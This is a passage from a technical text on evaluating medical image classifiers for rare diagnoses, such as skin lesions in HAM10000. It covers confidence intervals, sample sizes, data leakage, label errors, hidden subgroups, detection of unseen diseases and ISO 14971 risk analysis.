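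The two sets of recommendations disagree about summary scores for labels but agree on ranking, calibration and the cost of errors. For a dangerous class such as melanoma, a reader should ask for:

- **The full row of the confusion matrix, at the threshold in use.** In the example, the network missed 103 of 223 melanomas and gave 98 of them a benign label.
- **Specificity, and the positive predictive value at the clinic's prevalence.** Specificity for melanoma is 96.6%, and the positive predictive value is 14% if 1% of users' lesions are melanomas.
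- **The AUC against all other lesions and against the main lookalike.** For melanoma that means atypical moles, if the test data identify them.
- **Calibration near the threshold**, not only an average over all images.
- **Expected cost or net benefit, compared with referring everyone and referring no one.** The developer should state the assumed costs so that a clinic can substitute its own.

For a benign class, the column of the matrix (the lesions given that label) matters more than the row (the lesions that truly belong to the class). Recognising only 11 of 23 dermatofibromas does little harm in itself, and no cancer in the example got that label. The label "mole" is riskier, even though the network recognises 95% of moles, because 89 of the 1,410 lesions given that label were cancers or actinic keratoses.

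## How much a test with few positive cases can show

The fewer positive cases a test set has, the less finely it can measure sensitivity. *Less Is More* (Truong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) split HAM10000 so that all photographs of a lesion stayed together, and only 17 of its 1,503 test images show dermatofibromas. One more correct answer among those 17 raises sensitivity for dermatofibroma by 5.9 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 0.8. Balanced accuracy averaged 66.5% over three runs when the training set included three altered copies of every image that did not show a mole, and 66.7% without the copies. That difference of 0.2 points is less than a quarter of the change that one dermatofibroma image can make in a single run.

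### Intervals for small counts

Suppose a classifier flags 9 of the 10 patients in a test set who have a rare cancer. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, but ten other patients might well give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated tests. The exact interval, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval, uses the binomial distribution. Its lower limit is the sensitivity $p$ at which a result of 9 or better would have a chance of only 2.5%:

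$$10\,p^9(1-p) + p^{10} = 0.025$$

Solving for the lower limit gives 55.5%. The upper limit is 99.7%, the sensitivity at which the classifier would have a 2.5% chance of detecting 9 or fewer of the cancers. The classifier might therefore miss anywhere from hardly any to almost half of all such cancers.

The Wilson interval uses a normal approximation instead. With $\hat p$ as the measured sensitivity, $n$ as the number of positive cases and $z$ = 1.96, its limits are

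$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

A bootstrap estimates a score's uncertainty without a formula. A program builds thousands of new test sets by drawing cases at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score on each. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of these scores as the confidence interval.

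| Found | Exact | Wilson | Percentile bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 55.5% to 99.7% | 59.6% to 98.2% | 70% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69.2% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 100% to 100% |
| 11 of 23 | 26.8% to 69.4% | 29.2% to 67.0% | 26.1% to 69.6% |
| 59 of 59 | 93.9% to 100% | 93.9% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

When the classifier finds all ten patients, the bootstrap shows no uncertainty. Every positive case it resamples is one the classifier found, so every recalculated sensitivity is 100%. When a class is very small, some bootstrap test sets may also contain no positive cases, which leaves sensitivity undefined. Pham and colleagues had between 3 and 19 positive cases for each rare finding. With 3 positives among 1,500 images, about 5% of bootstrap test sets contain none.

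André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, checked how often such intervals contain the true value. They modelled the outputs of 19 networks on 12 medical classification tasks, drew thousands of artificial test sets from each model, and computed intervals for accuracy, which is a simple proportion like sensitivity. With ten cases, the Wilson interval typically contained the true value close to 95% of the time and the percentile bootstrap 91%. The difference was negligible from about 25 cases. The exact interval contained the true value more often than its stated confidence level, so it is wider than necessary, but for a safety claim that is better than being too narrow.

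The bootstrap is still useful for scores such as F1 and balanced accuracy, which have no simple interval formula. However, André and colleagues found that balanced accuracy needed about three times as many cases as accuracy for its bootstrap intervals to be similarly reliable. With 50 test cases, 18 of the 23 worst failures for balanced accuracy came from imbalanced datasets.

The imaginary skin network from the discussion of metrics found 120 of 223 melanomas and 11 of 23 dermatofibromas. The exact interval for melanoma runs from 47.0% to 60.5%, which is narrow enough to show that the network misses far too many melanomas. The interval for dermatofibroma runs from 27% to 69%.

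### How many positive cases a claim needs

Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that sensitivity exceeds 95%. The quickest way is a test without a single miss. If the true sensitivity were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all $n$ positive cases would be $0.95^n$, and this has to fall to 5% or less:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4$$

The test therefore needs 59 positive cases, with none missed, to show that sensitivity exceeds 95%. It would need 29 to show that sensitivity exceeds 90%, and 14 for 80%. These figures are for one-sided claims, which put the whole 5% risk of error on the low side. The developer would need 72 cases, again with none missed, to bring the lower limit of a two-sided interval above 95%.

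At a prevalence of 0.1%, a group of 59,000 unselected patients would include about 59 positive cases on average. The number of positive cases varies by chance, so a developer would need about 72,000 patients to be 95% sure of getting at least 59. Each patient also needs a reliable diagnosis to compare with the classifier's output.

Good classifiers often fail the 59-case test. One with a true sensitivity of 99% still has a 45% chance of missing at least one of the 59. A larger test that allows a miss or two is fairer to it:

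| Positive cases | Misses allowed | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 97% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 99% | Unselected patients at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 17% | 55% | 59,000 |
| 93 | 1 | 23% | 76% | 93,000 |
| 124 | 2 | 28% | 87% | 124,000 |

The developer has to choose the size of the test in advance. A developer who starts with 59 cases, sees one miss and then collects 34 more cases has two chances to pass. A classifier with a true sensitivity of exactly 95% would pass this two-step test 7.5% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

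HAM10000 contains 73 dermatofibromas. If a network trained on other data recognised all of them, the result would show only that its sensitivity exceeds 96%. Training a network on some of the 73 leaves fewer for testing it.

### Adding known positives

Few developers can examine 59,000 people to find 59 with a disease. The usual shortcut is enrichment, which means adding known positive cases from hospital archives to a sample of patients without the disease. Sensitivity depends only on the positive cases and specificity only on the negative ones, so developers can still estimate both.

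Predictive value, however, depends on the proportion of positive cases. The classifier with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity had a positive predictive value of only 1.8% at a prevalence of 0.1%. In a test with 59 positive and 590 negative cases, its positive predictive value would be about 64%.

Enrichment can also inflate measured sensitivity if the added cases are easier than those in the clinic, an error called spectrum bias. Suppose a classifier detects 98% of advanced melanomas and 70% of early ones. If 60% of the melanomas in the clinic are early, its sensitivity there is 81%. If only 20% of the archive's melanomas are early, the measured sensitivity will be about 92%. Adding more cases from the same archive narrows the interval around 92% without bringing the estimate closer to 81%.

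HAM10000 probably has spectrum bias in several directions. Tschandl and colleagues accepted a diagnosis by expert consensus only if two dermatologists independently judged the lesion unmistakably benign, and doctors had usually photographed those lesions for teaching. Dermatofibromas diagnosed this way are likely to be textbook examples. The researchers also removed blurred photographs and photographs of lesions under nails or on mucous membranes, which phone users might submit. But many of the moles are atypical ones from Vienna's monitoring programme, so the classifier might raise fewer false alarms per mole among phone users than in the test.

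A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among patients from the same source. Pınar, Yağın and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis*, trained six networks on HAM10000. The best had a balanced accuracy of 70.0% on held-out HAM10000 lesions, with a 95% confidence interval from 67.4% to 71.4%. On 15,172 images from a hospital in Barcelona, the same network scored 45.1%. The cameras, patients and mix of diagnoses all differed, so spectrum bias is only one possible reason for the drop.

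### Photographs of the same lesion

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases reaches the network during training, for instance because photographs of the same lesion are in both the training and test sets. DermaMNIST has leaked lesions, and so does another version of HAM10000. Truong and colleagues examined an existing split by image in which 765 lesions appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets.

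Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, measured the effect by training the same networks twice, once with the images divided at random and once with all photographs of each lesion kept together. ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 82.5% and EfficientNet-B0's from 89.9% to 85.0%. The accuracy of a third network, trained without ImageNet weights, fell from 81.7% to 79.5%.

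They did not report the effect for each class, but it may well be larger for dermatofibroma. That class has 1.6 images per lesion, compared with 1.2 for moles, so a dermatofibroma in the test set is more likely to have another photograph in the training set. Memorising one lesion also helps more when the class has so few in the training set.

Comparing scores before and after someone cleans a dataset is a poor way to measure leakage. In tests by Abhishek and colleagues, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 82.5% on their corrected version of DermaMNIST, compared with a published figure of 73.5% for the original. The correction moved every leaked lesion into the training set, which enlarged that set and left a smaller test set with different lesions.

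Other medical collections have the same problem. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* reports that 79% of the test images in a popular set of brain scans have a copy in the training set, usually mirrored or rotated. Grouping the images by patient lowered the accuracy of fine-tuned networks by 3.3 to 3.6 percentage points.

Leakage does not always raise the score noticeably. In *From benchmark to user*, 17% of the test images for an oral-health detector had near-duplicates in the training data, yet removing them changed its average precision only from 0.771 to 0.772. The detector did worse on these images than on the rest, perhaps because each showed more teeth or lesions, and this may have hidden any benefit from the leakage.

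Sometimes researchers cannot check whether images from one patient appear on both sides of a split. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients, but the public files do not identify the patients, so researchers cannot keep each patient's images together. HAM10000's public files identify lesions but not patients, so two moles from one person can still end up on opposite sides of a split.

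### Cross-validation does not add patients

Cross-validation lets every case serve as a test case. With five folds, a developer trains five networks, each on four-fifths of the data, and tests each on the remaining fifth. All 73 dermatofibromas then contribute to the estimate, instead of about 15. However, any form of the disease missing from the 73 will be missing from every fold. The pooled result also comes from five networks, while the phone will run a different one, usually trained afterwards on all the data.

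Repeating the procedure with three random seeds produces 219 predictions for the same 73 lesions. The repeats show how much the results vary between training runs, but they add no information about other patients. In an earlier version of their study, Pınar and colleagues treated five folds and three seeds as 15 independent results and found highly significant differences between 12 networks. They withdrew that analysis. In the new version, with six networks and one result per fold, balanced accuracy ranged from 66.4% to 70.0% and the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.216).

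The researchers had also standardised the image size and pretraining, so the miscounted seeds were only one reason for the change. A test on five results has little power, so the networks may still differ. Even these five results are not fully independent, because any two training sets share three-quarters of their images.

Several photographs of one lesion also count for less than the same number of separate lesions. If each lesion has $m$ images and the results on them have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images carry about as much information as

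$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For dermatofibroma, $m$ is about 1.6. With a correlation of 0.8, the 115 images are worth about 78.

Vaussenat and colleagues pooled the results from their folds. One network had an overall accuracy of about 81% but recognised only 18 of the 115 dermatofibroma images (15.7%). The Wilson interval for that rate is 10% to 23% if the images are treated as independent. They are not, so the correct interval is somewhat wider. The same network recognised only 45.2% of the 1,113 melanoma images, and with that many images, chance in the selection of cases cannot explain so poor a result.

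### Uncertain reference diagnoses

Every calculation so far assumes that the reference diagnosis is right. Suppose a share $e$ of the test cases labelled positive do not have the disease. The measured sensitivity will then be

$$(1-e)\times\text{sensitivity} + e\times(1-\text{specificity})$$

if the wrongly labelled cases are otherwise ordinary negatives. With 10% wrong labels, a classifier with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% appears to have a sensitivity of 86%.

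Wrong labels are particularly damaging in a test that allows no misses. Fitzpatrick17k is a collection of 16,577 skin photographs from two online atlases. According to Abhishek and colleagues, two dermatologists checked 504 of them for the collection's creators and found 3.4% mislabelled. If positive labels in a 59-case test were wrong that often, the chance that all 59 were right would be 13%, so a perfect classifier would usually fail. Abhishek and colleagues also found 1,425 pairs of almost identical photographs in the collection, and in 93 of them the two photographs had different diagnoses.

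Labelling errors can also hide missed cases. Suppose 50 patients have melanoma, but the reference method detects only 40. A classifier that flags 38 of those 40 has a measured sensitivity of 95%. If it flags only 4 of the other 10, it has found 42 of the 50 cases, and its true sensitivity is 84%. The 6 melanomas that both methods missed are counted as correct negatives. Both methods are most likely to miss the same cases when early disease resembles a harmless lesion.

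HAM10000's labels are better than Fitzpatrick17k's, but only 1.2% of the images from Vienna's monitoring programme have a pathology report. For most of that programme's moles, the label is based on one experienced dermatologist's judgement that they had not changed during follow-up. A very slow-growing melanoma could be labelled a mole this way, and a classifier that also called it a mole would be scored as correct.

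Tschandl and colleagues left out lesions with ambiguous pathology reports, which makes the labels more reliable but the test easier. If a classifier finds all 20 clear cases of a disease and none of 5 borderline ones, its sensitivity is 100% without the borderline cases and 80% with them. When a class is this small, a developer should report both figures and have several specialists review each borderline case.

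### Choosing on the test cases

A developer who tries many networks and reports the best test result will usually overstate the chosen network's performance. Suppose 12 networks all have a true sensitivity of 80% and are tested on the same 23 positive cases. If their mistakes were independent, the best of the 12 would detect 21.3 cases on average, for an apparent sensitivity of 92%. Real networks tend to miss the same difficult cases, which reduces the bias but does not remove it.

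Pınar and colleagues cut their list from 12 networks to 6 partly for this reason. The earlier version of their study reported a balanced accuracy of 87.0% for the best network, but they have since withdrawn that figure. The best of the six networks on HAM10000 reached 70.0% there but ranked second on the Barcelona data, where the network that ranked third on HAM10000 came first.

Choosing a threshold on the test cases has a similar effect. If a developer sets it just low enough to flag all ten positive cases, the reported sensitivity is 100%. But the next patient with the disease has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below all ten, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. The expected sensitivity is therefore about 91%, and there is a 35% chance that the true sensitivity is below 90%. The exact interval for ten out of ten does not account for this, because its formula assumes that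 the threshold was fixed before the test.

Developers can make the same mistake without noticing. Abhishek and colleagues found that the original code for Fitzpatrick17k used one set of images both to choose the best point in training and to report the final results.

The remedy is to make every choice on a validation set and use the test set once, but this splits the rare cases further. Truong and colleagues had 80 dermatofibroma images for training, 18 for validation and 17 for testing. One missed lesion among the 18 validation images could change which threshold looks best. With a class this small, a developer may do better to fix the network design and the rule for setting the threshold in advance, and keep more cases for the test.

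### How often published claims hold up

Companies applying to sell AI devices in the US must give the regulator confidence intervals, but researchers rarely publish them. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (2024) examined the 221 papers on segmentation (outlining organs or lesions) from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing. More than half gave no measure of variability, and only one gave confidence intervals.

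*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) also covered the conference's 126 classification papers. More than 80% of them claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% supported the claim with a significance test. The median lead over the second-best method was one percentage point of accuracy, and the median test set had 500 images.

Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-best method was in fact at least as good as the winner. This depends mainly on the cases that only one of the two methods gets right. Suppose one network classifies 80% of 500 images correctly, a second classifies 79% correctly, and both are right on 67%. Then only the first is right on 65 images, and only the second is right on 60. With no prior reason to favour either, the probability that the second network is at least as good is about 33%.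 Bringing it below 5% would take about 6,800 images. In the situations the researchers simulated, a one-point lead needed at least 4,000 images.

In 86% of the classification papers that could be analysed, the probability of a false claim was above 5%. In 58% it was above 30%, and the maximum possible is 50%, which is equivalent to a coin toss. A claim with a probability above 5% may still be true, and in most of these papers the winner is still more likely to be the better method.

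The 86% comes from only 43 papers, because the rest did not report everything the calculation needed. Christodoulou and colleagues had no access to the individual predictions, so they assumed an overlap between the two methods based on 12 other imaging tasks. Their conclusion held when they assumed a much larger or smaller overlap. Comparing the winner with the runner-up is a strict test, and many papers probably have safer leads over older methods. But the calculation ignores differences between training runs and the bias from picking the best of many attempts, both of which make false claims more likely.

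The same method shows how much a comparison on a rare class can establish. Suppose a new network recognises 14 of 23 dermatofibromas and the old one recognises 11, including 5 that only the new network recognises and 2 that only the old one does. Sensitivity has risen by 13 percentage points, but there is still a 14% chance that the new network is no better.

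## Subtypes, patient groups and diseases missing from the labels

A test report for the skin classifier might give one sensitivity for each of the seven diagnoses. The figure for melanoma averages over all forms of melanoma and all groups of patients, so it can look acceptable even if the classifier misses most cases of one dangerous form or most cases in one group. A disease without a label doesn't appear in the report, although some users will photograph it.

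### Rare forms of a common disease

Sensitivity for a class averages over its subtypes, so poor performance on a rare subtype barely lowers it. Suppose 10% of melanomas are nodular, a fast-growing and especially dangerous form, and the classifier detects 40% of those and 90% of the rest. Its sensitivity for melanoma is 85%, and would still be 81% if it detected no nodular melanomas. HAM10000 has a single label for all melanomas, so a developer would need to add subtype labels to notice the difference.

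*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines this problem in three sets of X-rays. Hidden stratification means that a class contains unlabelled subsets on which a network may perform very differently. The paper's best-known example is pneumothorax, which doctors often treat with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray.

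The researchers used a DenseNet-121 that another researcher had already trained on ChestXray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist who looked through the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. A radiologist then labelled the test cases by whether a drain was visible:

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
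|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain (80% of cases) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain (20%) | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The overall AUC was 0.87. If all three figures used the same negative images, it would have to be 0.91, so the comparisons probably differed in some detail. The network had presumably learned to recognise the drain as well as the disease. Patients with a drain are already being treated, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill. The overall AUC therefore mostly reflected performance on patients who had little to gain from the network.

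The second dataset came from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, where a network for detecting hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of 643 fractures. Its sensitivity was 91.1% for the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone, which made up 13% of the total but more than half of the roughly 12 misses. Sensitivity was 90.0% for the 38 fractures that a radiologist described as subtle.

A low score on a subtype is not always dangerous. On MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled "normal" or "abnormal", the AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. A radiologist found that only 60% of the images showing this disease were labelled "abnormal", so wrong labels may explain part of the low score. The disease is also rarely urgent.

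### Ways to find hidden subtypes

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for such subsets. All three use only the test set, so nobody has to relabel the much larger training set.

In schema completion, a specialist lists the important subtypes in advance and labels the test images with them. The researchers used this method to find the weakness in hip fractures. Professional bodies could agree on standard lists, but a list covers only what its writers think of, and new treatments or diseases can make it outdated. Labelling every combination of subtype, treatment and patient group would also take far too long.

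In an error audit, a specialist looks through the network's errors for a pattern. This takes less work and can reveal a problem nobody expected, such as the chest drains. But the specialist has to recognise the pattern, which is hard if a subtype appears only two or three times among the errors.

The third way is clustering, in which a program groups images with similar features and compares the groups' error rates. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried k-means, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups. For pneumothorax, 84% of cases in the low-error group had a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error group, so a person comparing the groups would probably have noticed the drains. For MURA, the groups had similar shares of joint degeneration (12% and 8%) and metal hardware (29% and 26%), so clustering did not reveal the known subtypes.

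The researchers considered only clusters with more than 100 cases. A random fifth of HAM10000 contains 223 melanomas, of which perhaps 20 would be nodular, so the same procedure could not isolate them. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that training tends to make a network discard details that do not help with the diagnosis, so its features may no longer contain the difference that a clustering program would need. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failures do not always follow the attributes available to developers, so hospital records may not help either.

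### Rare diseases in small patient groups

Dividing a rare class by patient group leaves few images in each group. A fifth of HAM10000 has 23 dermatofibroma images, and splitting them by two sexes and four age bands gives eight groups with an average of about three images each. In the smaller chest X-ray test set of Pham and colleagues, many such groups have five or fewer positive cases, and 69% of the images have no recorded age. Even if a classifier finds all five positives in a group, the exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity extends down to 48%.

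The make-up of the training data can cause real differences in classifier performance between groups. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, trained DenseNet-121 on ChestXray14 with different proportions of men and women. They kept the number of images with each disease the same for both sexes, so only the proportion of men and women changed. They repeated the experiment with 20 random splits and measured the AUC for each of 14 findings separately in men and women.

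Networks trained on only one sex did consistently worse on the other. When one sex made up 25% of the training images, the average AUC for that sex was still significantly lower than after training on equal numbers of men and women. Networks trained on the balanced set did about as well on each sex as networks trained on that sex alone. The pattern also held for a second X-ray collection and two other network designs.

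With tens of thousands of images, halving the number from one sex therefore did not measurably worsen results for that sex, but this may not hold for a class with 73 lesions. Small classes also become unbalanced by chance. If men and women are equally likely to have a disease, there is an 11% chance that one sex supplies at most two of the first ten patients. Larrazabal and colleagues changed the balance in all findings at once, so their experiment does not show how much an imbalance within a single rare class would harm results.

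More recent comparisons of patient groups mostly average over diseases. Li and colleagues compared their large vision-language model with three radiologists on 26 chest findings. The model's average accuracy differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between Asian, Black and White patients and by 5.7 points between age groups. The radiologists' accuracy differed by 11.8 to 14.4 points between age groups when they worked without the model. These results are encouraging, but a 30-point gap in one finding would change the average over all 26 by only about 1.2 points.

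The public HAM10000 dataset includes each patient's age and sex but not skin type, so a developer cannot use it to calculate sensitivity for melanoma on dark skin. The patients came from Vienna and Queensland and most were probably light-skinned, so there would be very few melanomas on dark skin to count even if skin type were recorded.

Patient groups also overlap with subtypes. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined networks that classify small regions of mammograms. Architectural distortion, a pulled or puckered pattern in the breast tissue, raised the risk of a missed abnormality even after the researchers adjusted for breast density, race and age. Neither race nor density was significantly associated with misses. Comparing results only by patient group could therefore have overlooked the higher risk with architectural distortion.

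### Diseases the network has never seen

HAM10000 has no class for invasive squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer that can spread. If a user photographs one with an app whose classifier was trained on HAM10000, the softmax function still divides all the probability among the dataset's seven classes, so the app may label the cancer a benign keratosis.

Out-of-distribution detection is meant to identify images unlike those in the training data, so that the app can withhold a diagnosis. The simplest method is the usual abstention rule, which rejects an image if its highest class probability is low. However, an unfamiliar image can also produce a very high probability. Logits are weighted sums of the features, so doubling every feature roughly doubles the logits. Doubling the logits in the earlier softmax example from 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 to 2.0, 4.4 and 0.6 raises the probability of "mole"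 from 69% to 90%, although the image that produces these larger logits may look like nothing in the training data.

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this overconfidence in a network that identifies surgical instruments. When the network answered "grasper", it gave that answer an average probability of 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from a different kind of operation, which used robotic instruments.

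Other methods measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$d(x) = \min_c\ (h-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu_c)$$

where $h$ holds the image's features, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how features vary within classes. Dividing by this variation makes an unusual value count for more if the feature normally varies little. A rare class causes trouble here too, because its average depends on few patients.

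### How often unseen diseases escape

*Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021) reports an unusually realistic test on 14,427 cases of skin disease from 17 sites in California and Hawaii, photographed with ordinary digital cameras. The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases served as known diseases. The researchers split the other 199 between the training, validation and test sets so that none of the 65 rare conditions in the test set appeared in training.

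The highest softmax probability separated 937 unseen cases from 1,192 known ones with an AUC of 72%, compared with 68% for the Mahalanobis distance. The researchers then gave each of 68 rare training conditions its own output and summed those outputs' probabilities to get a warning score. This raised the AUC to 79%, and combining five networks raised it to 83%. Variety in the training conditions seems to have helped, since the AUC was only 73% with 17 rare conditions and 77% with 34. The networks were far larger than a phone classifier, but a developer could use the same idea for skin diseases with too few images to form their own class.

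The best combination had an AUC of 89% for the 64 cases of high-risk unseen diseases. Its AUC was 94% for patients with dark brown or black skin, higher than for any group with lighter skin, but that comparison used only 18 unseen and 28 known cases.

An AUC of 83% still leaves many errors. At a true positive rate of 95%, Roy and colleagues report a false positive rate of 61% for the best combination and 81% for softmax probability from a single network. They do not say which cases count as positive, so the best detector either accepts 61% of cases of unseen diseases when it accepts 95% of cases of known ones, or rejects 61% of cases of known diseases when it catches 95% of cases of unseen ones. Either error rate would be hard to accept in a clinic. Readers have to check which cases each paper counts as positive, since *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) uses the second definition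 and the two studies below use the first.

A detector that guesses at random accepts 95% of unseen images by the first definition. Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods on tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. For unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, a detector using softmax probability accepted 92%, barely better than guessing. ViM, which combines features and logits, accepted 49%.

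The best method accepted only 12%, but mostly because it detected changes in scanner or stain. It combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers, including early ones that respond to colours and edges. Its performance dropped sharply when a new type of tumour came from the same scanner and hospital as the training images, as happens when a patient with an unseen disease visits the usual clinic.

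Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026), in *MARVEL*, tested a small network, ResNet-18, with an imbalance ratio of 50. Their method combines three classifiers, each tuned to a different part of the range from common to rare classes, with a fourth that they trained to separate medical images from everyday photographs. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images it accepted as known, averaged over seven training runs:

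| Unfamiliar images | Skin | Retina | Colon tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes left out of training | 94.7% | 91.2% | 83.9% |
| Moderate change of source | 3.5% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Larger change of source | 49.8% | 0.0% | 56.1% |
| Artificially damaged images | 16.3% | 13.9% | 22.6% |
| Everyday photographs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The method rejected all the everyday photographs, the kind a user might submit by mistake. Neither it nor the five rival methods did better than guessing on skin diseases missing from training, and the rivals accepted 95% to 96% of those images. One of the two missing classes was moles. The paper lists the other as melanoma, but also includes melanoma among the known classes. The second missing class was probably squamous cell carcinoma, the only class in that dataset on neither list.

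Suppose 100 of 10,000 lesions that users photograph are diseases missing from training. At these rates, the detector would flag about 5 of them, along with 495 lesions with known diagnoses. Those 495 might include many cases of rare diseases. Dermatofibroma and actinic keratosis together make up 4.4% of HAM10000, so a detector could reject every one of them and still accept 95% of the known images. Conformal prediction does not solve the problem, because its guarantee covers only diagnoses in the label set.

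A detector can miss even a change of camera. *Decodable but Not Accessible* (Tran, 2026) examined 13 versions of a skin network whose training, to prevent shortcuts, had penalised features that distinguish dermatoscopic images from smartphone photographs. Distance-based scores then had an AUC of about 0.40 for detecting the smartphone photographs, which tended to score as more typical than new dermatoscopic images. The features still contained some of the difference, since a classifier trained to separate the two sources had an AUC of 0.72 to 0.81. In Anudeep and Sundaresan's test, where training did not suppress the difference, their method accepted only 3.5% of photographs from the same smartphone collection. A developer who trains a network to ignore the camera therefore has to check separately that the detector still works.

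When a developer knows that a disease is missing from the labels, they can test whether the app still refers patients who have it. If the app labels most squamous cell carcinomas as basal cell carcinoma, it sends those patients to a doctor without recognising the disease as unfamiliar. Counting how many of several dozen confirmed squamous cell carcinomas the app refers would measure the danger more directly than the AUC of a detector for unfamiliar diseases. The test would not cover diseases that the developer did not include in it.

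### Whether finer slices only find noise

Anyone who divides a test set into enough small groups will find one with poor results. Suppose a test set has 20 groups with five positive cases each, and the true sensitivity is 80% in every group. Each group has about a 6% chance of showing a sensitivity of 40% or less, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 70%. Collecting new data or retraining the network because of that group would waste effort, and a different group would probably have the worst result in the next test.

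This objection is sound when a developer searches for the worst result and reports it as a finding. It applies much less to a few slices chosen before the test because a miss there would do serious harm. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to mark relevant subsets of the test data, and *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* asks for sensitivity with a confidence interval in each subgroup. Testing four slices of five cases each, instead of 20 such slices, reduces the chance of at least one false alarm from 70% to 21%.

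Choosing slices in advance shows the developer where to collect more cases, though a slice with only five is still too small to be informative. With 59 positive cases in each slice, a classifier with a true sensitivity of 80% would almost never score as low as 40% by chance. For the skin classifier, reasonable choices would be nodular melanoma, melanoma on dark skin, melanoma on the palms and soles, and squamous cell carcinoma. All four are hard to collect, but a developer who has named them can ask specialist centres for cases.

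A radiologist found the problem with chest drains by examining errors, without having chosen that subgroup in advance. A developer could have chosen it by asking which pneumothorax patients a missed diagnosis would harm most, since those are the patients who have not yet been treated. Other failures, such as one caused by a scanner's image processing, are much harder to foresee, so error audits are still worthwhile. The developer should test any pattern an audit reveals on new patients, because it will look stronger than it is in the cases that suggested it.

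## Building a safety case for a rare class

A developer who tests nodular melanoma separately has judged that missing it would do unusual harm. Medical device manufacturers make such judgements through hazard analysis, which traces how an error could injure someone. They can then write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. For a rare class, this argument usually fails because there is too little evidence.

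### From a wrong label to a harmed patient

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) explains its main terms. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people to it. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk.

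A wrong label on a phone screen can harm the user only indirectly. The consultancy Johner Institute treats incorrect information as one element in a chain of causes that can lead to a hazard. If the app gives a melanoma a low score, it advises the user not to see a doctor, the user waits, and the cancer may spread. A user whose dermatofibroma is labeled "mole" also stays at home, but that growth is harmless.

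The probability of harm can be split into two factors:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

where $P_1$ is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs and $P_2$ the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose 1% of the lesions that users photograph are melanomas, the app misses 5% of them, and one missed melanoma in five spreads because of the delay. Then $P_1$ is 5 in 10,000 lesions and $P$ is 1 in 10,000. If dermatofibromas are equally common and the app fails to recognise half of them, that mistake is ten times as frequent, but $P_2$ is close to zero.

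The app therefore needs a minimum sensitivity for melanoma but not for dermatofibroma. For dermatofibroma, the requirements are that the app gives few cancers that label and does not send too many people with benign lesions to a doctor. Van Vroonhoven advises manufacturers to assess less severe harms too, because they can occur often enough to pose a higher risk than more severe ones. For the app, these include the unnecessary biopsies that follow some false alarms.

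Manufacturers often place each risk on a chart with severity along one side and probability along the other. They can express probability per use, per device or within a population, and the choice matters for rare diseases. If a cancer appears in 1 of every 10,000 photographs, a classifier that misses every case creates a hazardous situation in only 0.01% of uses. A chart based on probability per use could put this failure in one of its lowest probability rows. The developer should therefore also set a limit on the miss rate among patients who have the disease.

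In June 2026 ISO, the standard's publisher, added guidance on machine learning, *Medical devices* (2026). The guidance applies to image classifiers like this one but excludes large language models and generative AI. According to BSI, the British standards body, it covers risks from training data, bias and changes in performance over time.

### AMLAS, stage by stage

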